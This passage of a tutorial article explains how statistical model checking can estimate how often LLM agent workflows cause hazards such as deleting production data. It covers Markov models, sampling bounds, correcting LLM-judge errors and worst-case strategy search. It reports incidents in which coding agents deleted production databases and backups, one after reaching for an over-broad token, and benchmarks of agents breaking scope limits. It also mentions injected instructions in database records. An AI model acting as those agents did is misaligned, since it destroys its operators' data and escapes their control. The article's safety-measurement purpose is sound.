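# Statistical model checking of multi-step LLM agent workflows for hazardous outcomes

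## Agent workflows as random processes

Statistical model checking (SMC) estimates how likely a random system is to reach some state, usually a bad one, by running the system many times and counting how often it does. The estimate has a stated margin of error and confidence level. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 2000s for systems too large to analyse exactly, and have since applied it to hardware, biological processes and computer security.

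An LLM agent workflow is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses an action, such as calling a software tool, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. Companies now let such programs change code, databases and cloud servers, and the programs occasionally destroy something. It is an open question whether statistical model checking (SMC) can estimate how often this happens.

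### A database agent

For example, an agent might maintain a company's database. The company keeps two copies, a live one that its customers depend on (production) and one for trying things out (staging). An engineer asks the agent to delete old test accounts from staging. The agent writes a plan, lists the tables and runs some queries. When a tool returns an error, the agent reads the message and tries something else. It can ask the engineer questions, and it stops when it judges the job done. It must never delete production records.

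Coding agents have deleted production databases in practice. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and every backup of PocketOS, a rental management platform, which was then down for 30 hours. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent hit a credential mismatch in staging, used an access token with far broader permissions than the task needed, and deleted everything with a single call to the hosting provider. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. That database held data on more than 1,200 executives.

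Stories like these show that hazardous outcomes can happen, but we can't estimate how often from them, because nobody has published how many times the same agents encountered a credential mismatch and asked for help instead.

### Why two runs differ

A run is one execution of the workflow from start to stop, and a trace is the run's recorded sequence of states and actions. If the engineer gives the database agent the same task a hundred times, the traces will not all match.

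Part of the variation comes from the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The surrounding software then draws one at random. A different word in the plan can lead to a different tool call ten steps later. An operator can reduce this randomness, but the tools also vary, because a query may time out, a password may have expired, or a colleague may have locked the table. Users vary too, and one engineer may read the agent's question and refuse while another types "yes" without looking. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, argue that the randomness of language models breaks the assumptions of classical verification.

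One clean run is therefore weak evidence of safety. We want to know the probability that a run produces a hazardous outcome, and we need a few terms to define it.

### States, policies and Markov chains

A state describes the agent and its environment at one moment. For the database agent, it consists of the conversation so far, the contents of both databases, and the credentials the agent can access. A hazardous state is one the analyst has declared unacceptable, here any state in which production records are gone. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action, here the language model together with its instructions and sampling settings.

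A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on the present state. Here is a very small one for the database agent, with invented probabilities:

| Present state | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|
| planning | working 1.00 |
| working | working 0.70, error 0.10, finished 0.20 |
| error | working 0.90, finished 0.09, deleted 0.01 |
| finished | none (the run is over) |
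| deleted | none (the hazard has occurred) |

The reachability probability is the probability that a run enters a chosen set of states, here just "deleted". The probability of any single path is the product of the probabilities along it. The shortest fatal path goes planning, working, error, deleted, and has probability 1 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Longer fatal paths go round the loop between working and error a few more times, and there are infinitely many of them. Two equations add them all up. Write $w$ for the probability of ever reaching "deleted" from "working", and $e$ for the same from "error":

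$$w = 0.70\,w + 0.10\,e, \qquad e = 0.90\,w + 0.01$$

The solution is $w = 1/210$, or about 0.0048. Since planning always leads to working, this is also the probability of reaching the hazard in a whole run. Analysts often care only about a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Within ten steps of the start, the probability is about 0.0039, slightly lower because some paths to the hazard are longer.

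Suppose that after an error the agent asks the engineer whether it may use a broader token. The model remains a Markov chain only if it includes a probability that the engineer agrees. If the analyst leaves the answer open instead, the model becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a Markov chain with choices left open in some states for a policy, a user or an attacker to make. An MDP has a highest and a lowest reachability probability instead of a single one, because the probability depends on who makes the choices and how. The database environment is also an MDP while the agent's actions are left open. Adding the language model gives those actions probabilities, and if the users' behaviour also has fixed probabilities, the process is purely random.

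A real agent is surely not a Markov chain with the states in the table. The table puts the chance of deletion after an error at 0.01 whether it is the first error or the fifth, but a language model reads its whole transcript and may well behave differently after five failures. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) makes the realistic assumption that an agent's actions come from a policy "conditioned on the interaction history".

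Defining the state as the full history of the run plus the present condition of the environment always works, because the next step cannot depend on anything missing from the state. But an agent with 20 possible actions and a horizon of 50 steps has about $10^{65}$ possible action sequences, not counting the different queries it could write or the different replies it could get. The history also grows at every step, so no run visits the same state twice, and two runs seldom share a state after the first few steps. Nobody can write this chain down or estimate its probabilities from logs. A chain small enough to write down requires a state abstraction, a rule that maps the full history and environment to one of a small number of states, such as "working" and "error" in a very crude abstraction.

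### Three kinds of model checking

Ordinary model checking takes a finite model of a system and a property written in a formal logic, and searches the model for a violation. It reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, usually gives a counterexample. For the chain above and the property "no run ever reaches deleted", it would report a violation and give the path planning, working, error, deleted. That result is correct but not much help with language models. Token sampling leaves some probability on a great many actions, so a violation is nearly always possible if the agent holds an access token for production. Ordinary model checking is more useful for analyzing the permissions around the agent, because if no sequence of calls can reach production, the agent's probabilities don't matter.

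Probabilistic model checking takes a model with all its states and all its probabilities written out, and a property with a number in it. The usual language for such properties is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. The requirement "the hazard is reached within 50 steps with probability at most 0.001" becomes

$$P_{\le 0.001}\,[\,F^{\le 50}\ \textit{deleted}\,]$$

where $F^{\le 50}$ stands for "at some point in the next 50 steps". The software then computes the probability numerically, much as the two equations did above, and compares. The toy chain fails this test, since its probability at 50 steps is already about 0.0048. The result is as exact as the arithmetic, and the method copes with MDPs by computing the highest and lowest probabilities. Its weakness is size, because the computation has to represent every state.

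SMC works from randomly sampled runs instead of a written-out model. It needs a way to generate the runs, a property that a checker can decide from a finite run, and the error and confidence the analyst will accept. It returns an interval for the probability that the property holds. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2024) requires this interval to be no wider than the analyst specified and to contain the true probability with at least the chosen confidence, typically 95%. Alternatively, the analyst can name a threshold, and SMC decides whether the probability is above or below it, with a limit on the chance of error. *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem* (Legay and Viswanathan, 2009) explains the method with a coin of unknown bias. Each run is one flip, which comes up "hazard"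 or "no hazard", and the inner workings of the coin are irrelevant.

Statistical model checking (SMC) is attractive for language models because it only requires a system that can be executed. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) stresses this and adds that the system generally need not be Markov. The exception is properties that nest one probability inside another, such as "with probability 0.99 the agent stays in states from which deletion has probability below 0.001". Checking such a property requires knowing how risky each state is, which a single run through the state cannot reveal. Plain reachability properties need no such exception. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) notes that SMC avoids state-space explosion and does not rely on memorylessness.

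SMC needs a great many runs to give a precise answer, and that answer still has a small chance of being wrong. In this basic form, SMC also cannot handle choices whose probabilities are unspecified. If nobody has said how likely the engineer is to type "yes", there is no single distribution to draw runs from, and Legay and Viswanathan point out that one cannot tell several distributions apart just by running the system. An analyst therefore has to decide how the database agent's users behave before sampling its runs.

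### Where the method came from

Two groups developed SMC at about the same time. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), by Younes and Simmons at Carnegie Mellon, gives a procedure for deciding whether a property holds with at least some probability $\theta$. The procedure needs only sample runs of the system. The user sets one limit on the chance of rejecting a true property and another on the chance of accepting a false one. If the true probability is almost exactly $\theta$, no finite number of runs can decide the question reliably, so the user also specifies a narrow band around $\theta$ within which either verdict is acceptable.

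Acceptance sampling is a technique from factory quality control in which inspectors check some of the items in a lot and use the results to accept or reject the whole lot. Younes and Musliner (2002), in *Probabilistic plan verification through acceptance sampling*, applied it to plans that a control system had generated by rules of thumb, to check that they were safe enough to use. This looks like the closest precedent for the LLM problem, because the planner also produced plausible plans without guarantees, and someone had to test them from outside.

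The other group was in Paris, where Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008) date their own work on sampling approximations to 2001. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimated the probability itself instead of testing it against a threshold, and fixed the number of runs in advance. They compared their program with PRISM, the best-known probabilistic model checker, on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about processes competing for shared resources. With 3 philosophers PRISM finished in 0.4 seconds and sampling took 35. PRISM was still ahead at 20. At 25 philosophers the model had about $10^{24}$ states, and PRISM needed 2,470 seconds against 531 for sampling. At 30 it ran out of memory, while the sampling program went on to 100 philosophers in under two and a half hours. Sampling, in other words, was the worse choice until the model got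 big. (The machine had 512 megabytes of memory, so the crossover would come later today, but the shape of the comparison is the same.)

*Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) addresses the harder case of a deployed system that the analyst can observe but not run on demand. A company with agent logs but no test environment is in the same position. An analyst with a fixed set of traces can't guarantee an error bound in advance, so Sen and colleagues reported how strong the evidence was and allowed the answer "don't know". According to Legay and Delahaye, Younes later showed that Sen and colleagues' solution was incorrect and proposed another.

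### Sampling the agent, or analysing a model of it

An analyst can estimate the database agent's risk by treating the agent as a black box and sampling its runs, or by learning its transition probabilities and analysing the learned model. Budde and colleagues make the same distinction within SMC and call the second approach "model-based SMC".

To sample the agent, the analyst builds a test environment with a fake production database, starts the real agent on a task, and lets it run until it stops or reaches the horizon. A checker looks for missing production records, then the analyst resets everything and repeats. This estimates how often this agent, on these tasks and in this environment, deletes production records within the horizon. The estimate needs no Markov assumption because the analyst counts whole runs, so it doesn't matter how much the agent remembers within a run. The runs must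 be independent draws from the same distribution, so a reset that leaves behind files from an earlier run would make the estimate unreliable.

Statistical model checking (SMC) is hard to apply to agent workflows because each run is slow and expensive. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) gives a rare measurement of this. It applied SMC to a social simulation twice, once in its original form and once with a language model controlling one of the simulated individuals. Both versions needed only 20 runs, but the original took about 2 seconds in total and the version with the language model took 8,917, because each run involved 61 model calls of roughly 7.3 seconds each. Twenty runs were enough only because the outcome hardly varied and the paper used a confidence interval 0.1 wide, which would be useless for a hazard that occurs once in a thousand runs. Seeing such a hazard about ten times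 takes some 10,000 runs, which would take 52 days at the same speed, one after another. The runs can easily be spread over many machines to finish sooner, but this doesn't reduce the total cost.

To analyse a model, the analyst starts with existing traces. A state abstraction turns each trace into a sequence of a few simple states, and the frequencies of the moves between them become the probabilities of a Markov chain. In Wang and Wei's household robot example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", so that transition gets a probability of 16.85%. A probabilistic model checker can then check properties of the chain with very little computation. Wang and Wei use the checker while the agent is working to estimate, from the current state, how likely the rest of the run is to stay safe. This monitoring adds less than 50 milliseconds for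 household agents.

An analyst can also use such a model to answer questions that would otherwise require new runs of the real agent. Suppose better credentials halved the error rate in the toy chain from 0.10 to 0.05, with the difference added to the probability of moving to "working". Simple algebra then gives a deletion probability of about 0.0024, down from 0.0048. The analyst can also leave the engineer's reply unspecified and compute the worst case over the possible replies.

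But all of these answers describe how often *the model* reaches the hazard. Whether the agent reaches it equally often depends on the abstraction. The "error" state in the toy chain combines query time-outs, which are mostly harmless, with credential mismatches, one of which set off the PocketOS deletion. A chain that averages over the two will underestimate the probability of the hazard for an agent that has just met a mismatch, and solving the equations more carefully will not reveal this. Dantas and colleagues list inaccurate formal models among the weak points of agent verification generally.

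This choice is separate from the one between exact and statistical methods, because an analyst can also sample from a finite model. PRISM has a mode for this, and its manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends it for models too large for the normal computation. The samples are runs of the finite model and don't involve the language model. The confidence interval therefore covers only sampling error, and if the abstraction is wrong, taking more samples brings the estimate closer to an incorrect value.

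## Defining the hazard, the horizon and the inputs

Whether an analyst samples the database agent or analyses a model of it, a program has to check whether the hazard occurred in a run. Company rules are rarely precise enough for that. For example, the rule "never delete production records without approval" doesn't specify whether a "yes" typed at the start of a run covers a deletion forty steps later, whether it covers every table or only the one the agent asked about, or whether the agent breaks the rule if it deletes a table and then restores it from a backup. The analyst has to answer these questions before measuring anything, because different answers give different probabilities.

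### From a sentence to a property

The usual first step is to attach labels to states. A label is a yes-or-no fact that a program can read from the recorded state. Here *deleted* is true if a production record has gone missing, and *approved* is true from the moment the engineer approves the deletion. A trace then becomes a sequence of labelled steps, and the agent has broken the rule if *deleted* becomes true before *approved* does. In PCTL, a limit on how often this may happen looks like this:

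$$P_{\le 0.001}\,[\,\neg\textit{approved}\;\,U^{\le 50}\;\textit{deleted}\,]$$

$P_{\le 0.001}$ and the 50-step horizon work as in the earlier formula. $\neg$ means "not", and $U$ means "until". The condition to the left of $U$ holds at every step until the condition on its right becomes true, which must happen at some point. So the formula requires the probability that production records disappear within 50 steps without earlier approval to be at most 0.001.

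Language models have so far done poorly at writing these formulas. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Incorrect translations are often still valid syntax, so the checking software accepts them and computes the probability of something other than the intended hazard.

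The analyst must also decide whether a failed attempt counts. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that test clients' computer systems for security holes, and it counts a forbidden tool call as a violation even if the target returned an error. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only executed actions, not proposed or blocked ones. Both definitions are reasonable, but if a permission check blocks an agent's attempts to delete the production environment, the agent's hazard rate is zero under the second definition and possibly high under the first.

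### Deadline rules

Some rules have a time limit, such as "after a credential error, ask the engineer within 3 steps". No label on a single state can show whether the agent has kept this rule, because the answer depends on how long ago the error occurred. The standard remedy is a small automaton, a machine with a few states that reads the trace one step at a time and remembers only what the rule needs:

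| Automaton state | Agent asks the engineer | Credential error | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | 3 left | idle |
| 3 left | idle | 2 left | 2 left |
| 2 left | idle | 1 left | 1 left |
| 1 left | idle | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

A deadline of $K$ steps needs $K+2$ states. A second error during the countdown doesn't restart it, because the first deadline still applies and one question meets both deadlines.

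The analyst runs the automaton alongside the workflow and treats the pair (workflow state, automaton state) as the new state. If the workflow was a Markov chain, the pair is one too, because the labels fully determine the automaton's next move. The agent misses a deadline exactly when the pair reaches "violated", so a rule about timing has become an ordinary reachability problem, and every method for estimating reachability applies to it. The same construction works for other rules with time limits in them, including traffic rules like those in Wang and Wei's ProbGuard study. The requirement becomes

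$$P_{\ge 0.99}\,[\,G^{\le 50}\;\neg\textit{violated}\,]$$

where $G^{\le 50}$ means "at every step up to step 50". This is equivalent to $P_{\le 0.01}[F^{\le 50}\,\textit{violated}]$, since a run either avoids the violation throughout or reaches it at some point.

The table leaves out one case, in which the agent meets a credential error and then declares the job finished with two steps left. The agent has complied if the rule is meant to stop it from continuing after the error, but not if the rule is meant to make sure the engineer learns that a password has expired. The analyst therefore has to add a row for the end of the run.

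An automaton can also express a stricter approval rule. In the first formula, one approval covers all later deletions. If each approval should cover only one deletion, the automaton needs one state for "no approval outstanding" and another for "one outstanding". A deletion uses up the outstanding approval, and a deletion without one moves the automaton to the "violated" state.

### Why the horizon matters

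Both formulas have a horizon. Without one, a sampled run in which nothing bad has happened so far doesn't show that nothing bad ever will. PRISM's manual illustrates this with two properties. Ten steps are always enough to decide "reaches the end within 10 steps", but some paths leave "ever reaches the end" undecided however long they get. PRISM stops each path at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if it still cannot evaluate the property. A property such as "every lock the agent takes is eventually released" is even harder to check, because at any point in an endless run, the next few steps can reverse the apparent verdict.

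Most agent runs stop by themselves, and it is then known whether the hazard occurred. A run cut off by a budget, such as the 100 tool calls and one hour that Caldwell and colleagues allow, might have reached the hazard later. If an analyst wants the probability of *ever* deleting production and counts cut-off runs as safe, the estimate will be too low. In the toy chain, a ten-step limit leaves out almost a fifth of the risk. Discarding the cut-off runs is no better, since long runs are probably the ones in which tools kept failing. A simpler approach is to make the budget the horizon and report the probability of the hazard within it. The budget should preferably be in steps, because a faster server changes the probability when the limit is in minutes.

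### Checking the end state or asking a language model

The judge is the program or model that decides whether a trace contains the hazard. For the database agent, it could compare the production tables before and after the run. This comparison detects lasting changes to the tables with almost no errors, but it misses a table that the agent deleted and restored, or a leaked password, which leaves the tables unchanged. It also cannot determine whether "ok, carry on" was an approval. A language model that reads the whole trace can attempt to judge all three cases. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* combines the two methods, with fixed checks on tool arguments, results and changes to the environment, and a language model only where a violation requires interpretation.

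Where someone can write a fixed rule, language models do a worse job of applying it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, wrote 125 forbidden-action rules for a set of agent tasks and matched them automatically against tool calls and server logs. They also gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the full conversation, every tool call and the source code of the grader. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules had found. When they added the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms in 50 clean cases. Human reviewers who didn't know which method had flagged what sided with the rules on all 12. Across 14 agent models the judge missed 37 of 96. (Only violations that the rules caught went into these totals, so they can't show what the rules themselves missed.)

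*ScopeBench* shows how many violations an end-state check can miss. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent is told to retrieve a secret string that it can reach only by breaking the client's stated limits, so submitting the string proves a violation. This check found 227 violations in 1,440 runs. A language-model judge then read the remaining 1,213 runs and flagged another 331, including 46 in which the agent had found the string but not submitted it. To test the judge, an expert labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing its verdicts, and found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones. At that rate, about 240 of the 331 flags were correct, so the end-state check missed roughly as many violations as it found.

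Caldwell and colleagues found no violations in a sample of 50 unflagged runs, so they put the judge's sensitivity, the share of true violations it flags, at 100%. That is optimistic, because the same result is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 6% among unflagged runs. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 50 violations in the 882 unflagged runs, and its sensitivity would be nearer 80%.

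A judge's error rates can also change with the agent. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares one judge with human labels on the same requests, answered by agents with and without stored memories. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses (4.5%) from agents without memories and 112 of 678 (16.5%) from agents with them. An analyst who measured the judge's error rates on agents without memories, then used the judge on agents with them, would report a rise in hazards partly caused by the judge's higher false-positive rate.

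Human labels are not a perfect standard either. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 160 agent traces as safe or unsafe and agreed on 128. The language-model judge matched the human label on 109 of those 128. Caldwell and colleagues' five annotators were unanimous on 68 of 100 traces. Where annotators disagree, the hazard itself is somewhat vague, and a better judge will not fix that.

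### Judge error when the hazard is rare

False alarms do the most damage when the hazard is rare. Let $p$ be the true probability of the hazard, TPR (true positive rate) the share of hazardous runs that the judge flags, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of harmless runs that it flags. Then

$$\text{observed rate} = p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

Suppose the agent deletes production in one run in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of deletions and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, a far lower false alarm rate than the language-model judges above achieved. The judge would then flag a fraction $0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.001$ of runs, or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times the true deletion rate. Only about 8% of the flagged runs would contain a deletion. More runs would not correct the error, because the confidence interval would narrow around 0.0011.

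Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for $p$, a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The two error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of traces that humans have also labelled. Lee and colleagues widen the confidence interval to allow for the set's limited size. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge does little better than chance.

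For rare hazards, even with a good judge, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated FPR. In the example, the denominator is 0.899, but the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the judge's real FPR is 0.0011 but the calibration estimate is 0.0010, the corrected hazard estimate is 0.0002, double the true value. If the real FPR is 0.0009 and the calibration estimate is the same, the corrected estimate is negative. Estimating the FPR to within 10% would take around 380,000 labelled harmless traces. The correction works well enough in *ScopeBench*, where violations are common. There it lowers the estimated violation rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 30% to about 23%.

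A remedy that takes less work is to have people read every flagged trace. In 10,000 runs of the example, the judge flags about 11 traces, which a person can check in an afternoon. This removes most false alarms but doesn't recover any misses, so the fraction of runs with confirmed flags estimates $p \cdot \text{TPR}$. Measuring the TPR requires hazardous traces. If the hazard is rare, the analyst will probably have to stage them, and staged deletions may be easier to spot than real ones.

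An automatic check can also miss every defect, and no formula can recover the true rate from zero flags. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a company's food-ordering agent whose automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The language-model judge often detected such defects, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate.

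For a hazard with a probability of around one in 10,000, a narrow definition that a program can check exactly is usually more useful than a broad one that needs a language model. The analyst can often set up the workflow to make an exact check possible. For example, if the agent has to request approval through a tool that records the table's name and the engineer's answer, a program can check the "without approval" condition by searching the log.

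### Detectors whose errors go together

A judge may combine several detectors, and their errors may be correlated. If a redaction tool misses a customer's name with probability 0.1, running it twice on the same file doesn't reduce the risk to 0.01, because it will probably miss the same name again. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds no matter how the errors are correlated.

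In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and emails the result to an outside company. A classifier gives A a 0.9 probability of containing sensitive data and B a 0.2 probability, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The email leaks sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails. If the errors are independent, the probability of a leak from A is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the total probability of a leak is $0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272$. In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is sensitive and B is not. The two kinds of leak then never overlap, and the total is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. A monitor that blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more would block this one under the worst-case calculation but send it if it assumed independence.

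For longer traces, Solko-Breslin and colleagues write the rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, and build a graph of how each fact follows from earlier ones. Finding the exact worst case is a linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints, but it needs a variable for every combination of true and false facts, so the number of variables doubles with each added fact. The researchers therefore keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, which a computer can solve quickly. Dropping the other constraints can only raise the maximum, so the result is never below the exact worst case.

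They tested the method on 197 command-line traces from the Intercode benchmark, 377 tool-use traces from ATBench and six tasks about leaks in cryptographic code. On Intercode, with blocking thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the method blocked every trace whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold and no others. Random sampling that assumed independence caught 60%, 70% and 64% of them. On ATBench, the new method blocked a few traces unnecessarily at the highest threshold, where 98.3% of its blocks were correct. It took 0.22 seconds per trace on Intercode and 0.30 on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 for Praline, an earlier tool. Praline was faster on the cryptographic tasks.

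The perfect detection score was guaranteed because the tests used the exact worst-case bound as the right answer, rather than whether anything leaked, and the method never goes below that bound. Its low rate of unnecessary blocking is more informative. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also generated the classifier probabilities for the agent traces at random, and left out traces with more than 12 input facts and rules because they couldn't compute the exact answer for them. On long runs that merge many files, the bound can rise to 1, which is correct but gives no useful information about the risk. The bound also applies only to one trace that the agent has already produced. Estimating how often the agent produces risky traces requires a distribution over runs.

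### Fixing the inputs

The probability that an agent deletes production is undefined until someone specifies what the agent will face. The mix of tasks matters most. Suppose the agent deletes production in 2% of the tasks where it meets a credential mismatch and never otherwise. If 1% of tasks involve a mismatch, the overall probability is 0.0002. If half the tasks in a test suite involve one, the probability for the same agent is 0.01, fifty times as high. Safety benchmarks also tend to overrepresent risky situations. Caldwell and colleagues estimated violation rates of 13% to 66% across eight models, and they call these upper bounds for work in which the agent could also reach the goal by an allowed route.

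Simulated users matter too. Ye and colleagues reran 38 consultation tasks with a different language model playing both the user and the judge. The share of tasks passed in all three attempts fell from 68.4% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 65.8% to 34.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because both roles changed at once, the user's contribution to the drop is unknown, and these are success rates rather than hazard rates. Still, a simulated engineer who answers questions vaguely could easily shift a deletion rate by as much.

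Tools need a specification as well. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues made each call to a simulated service fail or stall with a fixed probability, up to 0.6. Agents could still usually complete a task in at least one of three attempts, but the share of tasks they completed in all three fell by up to 24 percentage points. The simulated failures were independent, whereas real outages come in clusters. A database that is down for ten calls in a row may lead an agent to take more drastic action than ten scattered errors would.

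Fixing the tasks, users and tools gives the analyst a distribution to sample from. A later section covers whether that distribution resembles the one in deployment. An attacker, such as someone who plants instructions in a database record for the agent to read, is harder to model this way. The analyst can fix a list of attacks and how often each occurs, but the resulting probability holds only for that list, and a real attacker will look for any attack that works.

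### Choices left open

The alternative is to leave the attacker's choices open, as in a Markov decision process, and look for the worst case. A strategy is a rule for making every open choice, and the worst case is the highest reachability probability under any strategy.

For example, if the agent in the toy chain now asks the engineer for a broader access token after an error, it deletes production with probability 0.02 if the engineer agrees and 0 if the engineer refuses. In both cases it goes back to working with probability 0.90 and otherwise finishes. Across the engineer's strategies, the probability that a run ends in deletion has a maximum of about 0.0095, when the engineer always agrees, and a minimum of 0. When an analyst samples this model, PRISM displays a warning and settles each open choice by a fair coin flip, which gives 0.0048, about half the maximum.

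An analyst can search for the maximum hazard probability by sampling many strategies. Storing a strategy as a table of choices would require an entry for every state, which sampling is meant to avoid. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) instead represents each strategy as a 32-bit number. When a run reaches a state with $k$ options, the software joins this number to a description of the state, applies a hash function (which scrambles its input into a seemingly random number), and uses the remainder on division by $k$ to pick an option. The same strategy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, and the software stores only the strategy's number. The analyst draws many such numbers, estimates the hazard probability under each, and keeps the highest estimate.

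The highest of many noisy estimates is probably too high, so D'Argenio and colleagues run the selected strategies again with fresh samples and divide the permitted error among them. This doesn't help if the worst strategy was never sampled. If an attack works only when the attacker makes the right choice at each of 20 yes-or-no points, about one strategy in a million succeeds, and 10,000 random strategies have a 1% chance of including one that does. Their experiments looked for the best trade-offs between several goals. On a small treasure-hunting problem, the worst point they found was within 7% of the optimum, but on a large problem about carrying breakable bottles, it was off by a factor of between 43 and 117.

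Sampling strategies therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum probability of the hazard. This is less useful than an upper bound because it can show that a workflow is unsafe but never that it is safe. The bound is likely to be well below the maximum when the inputs are free text, since an attacker can write anything and almost all randomly chosen text is harmless. There are few strategies to search when the input comes from an engineer who can only answer "yes", "no" or "explain".

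## Estimating the probability by running the workflow

Once the analyst has fixed the hazard, the horizon and the inputs, estimating the probability takes only a loop. For the database agent, it goes like this:

1. Restore both databases, the credentials and the agent's memory to their starting condition, and draw a task at random from the task distribution.
2. Run the agent until it stops, reaches the horizon or deletes a production record.
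3. Record a 1 if the judge finds the hazard in the trace, and a 0 if not.
4. Repeat until a stopping rule ends the experiment. Then report the number of hazards $k$, the number of runs $n$, and an interval for the probability.

The estimate is $\hat p = k/n$. If every run has the same probability $p$ of producing the hazard, and no run affects another, then $k$ follows the binomial distribution:

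$$P(k \text{ hazards in } n \text{ runs}) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This formula uses only one bit from each run and doesn't otherwise depend on what happens during the run, so the process doesn't have to be Markov.

The two conditions on the runs need more care. Runs aren't independent if the agent saves notes that a later run can read, or if software caches the model's replies and reuses them. They don't have the same distribution if the provider updates the model halfway through. This is a reasonable concern, and *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) opens with an invented example in which a support agent routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after an unannounced update. A later section covers subtler correlations between runs. The judge's errors also affect the estimate, so $p$ here is strictly the probability that the judge flags a run.

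### A new task for every run

It is tempting to write a hundred good test tasks and run each of them many times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show what this costs. They treat a run as two draws, first a task from the population of tasks and then a trajectory for that task. Let $\rho$ be the agent's probability of success on a task, and $\tau^2$ the variance of $\rho$ across tasks. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the average has variance

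$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{MN}$$

The formula also applies when $\rho$ is the probability of a hazard. More runs per task shrink only the second term. For a fixed total of $MN$ runs, the variance is smallest when every run uses a different task.

The difference can be large for rare hazards. The agent from the previous section deletes production in 2% of tasks with a credential mismatch and never otherwise. When 1% of tasks have a mismatch, its true hazard probability is 0.0002. An analyst who draws 100 tasks and runs each 300 times has a 37% chance of drawing no task with a mismatch. None of the 30,000 runs would then delete production, and the analyst would report with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.0001. If the analyst instead ran 30,000 different tasks once each, the chance of seeing no deletions would be about 0.25%.

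Repeated runs of the same tasks can still be used to estimate how often the agent fails on those tasks. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish this narrower goal from the broader one, and add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Fixing the number of runs in advance

The simplest stopping rule comes from an inequality usually named after Hoeffding, or in this field after Okamoto. It limits the chance that the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a permitted error probability $\delta$ gives

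$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 18,445 runs. PRISM's manual gives the same formula for one of its four sampling methods.

The bound holds for every value of $p$, including $p = 0.5$, where the outcomes vary most, so it requires more runs than necessary when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. A margin of 0.01 is too wide for a hazard with a probability of 0.001, since the interval would run from zero to eleven times the true value. Such a hazard needs a much smaller margin, and each halving of the margin quadruples the number of runs.

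For rare hazards, the relative error matters more. The standard error of $\hat p$, divided by $p$, is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$, or roughly $1/\sqrt{np}$. Getting it down to 10% takes about $100/p$ runs, enough to see about a hundred hazards. The estimate is then within 20% of the truth about 95% of the time. The table compares this number of runs with the number Hoeffding's bound requires for the same 20% margin, and with the number needed just to show that the probability is below a given value when no run produces a hazard.

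| Aim, at about 95% confidence | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
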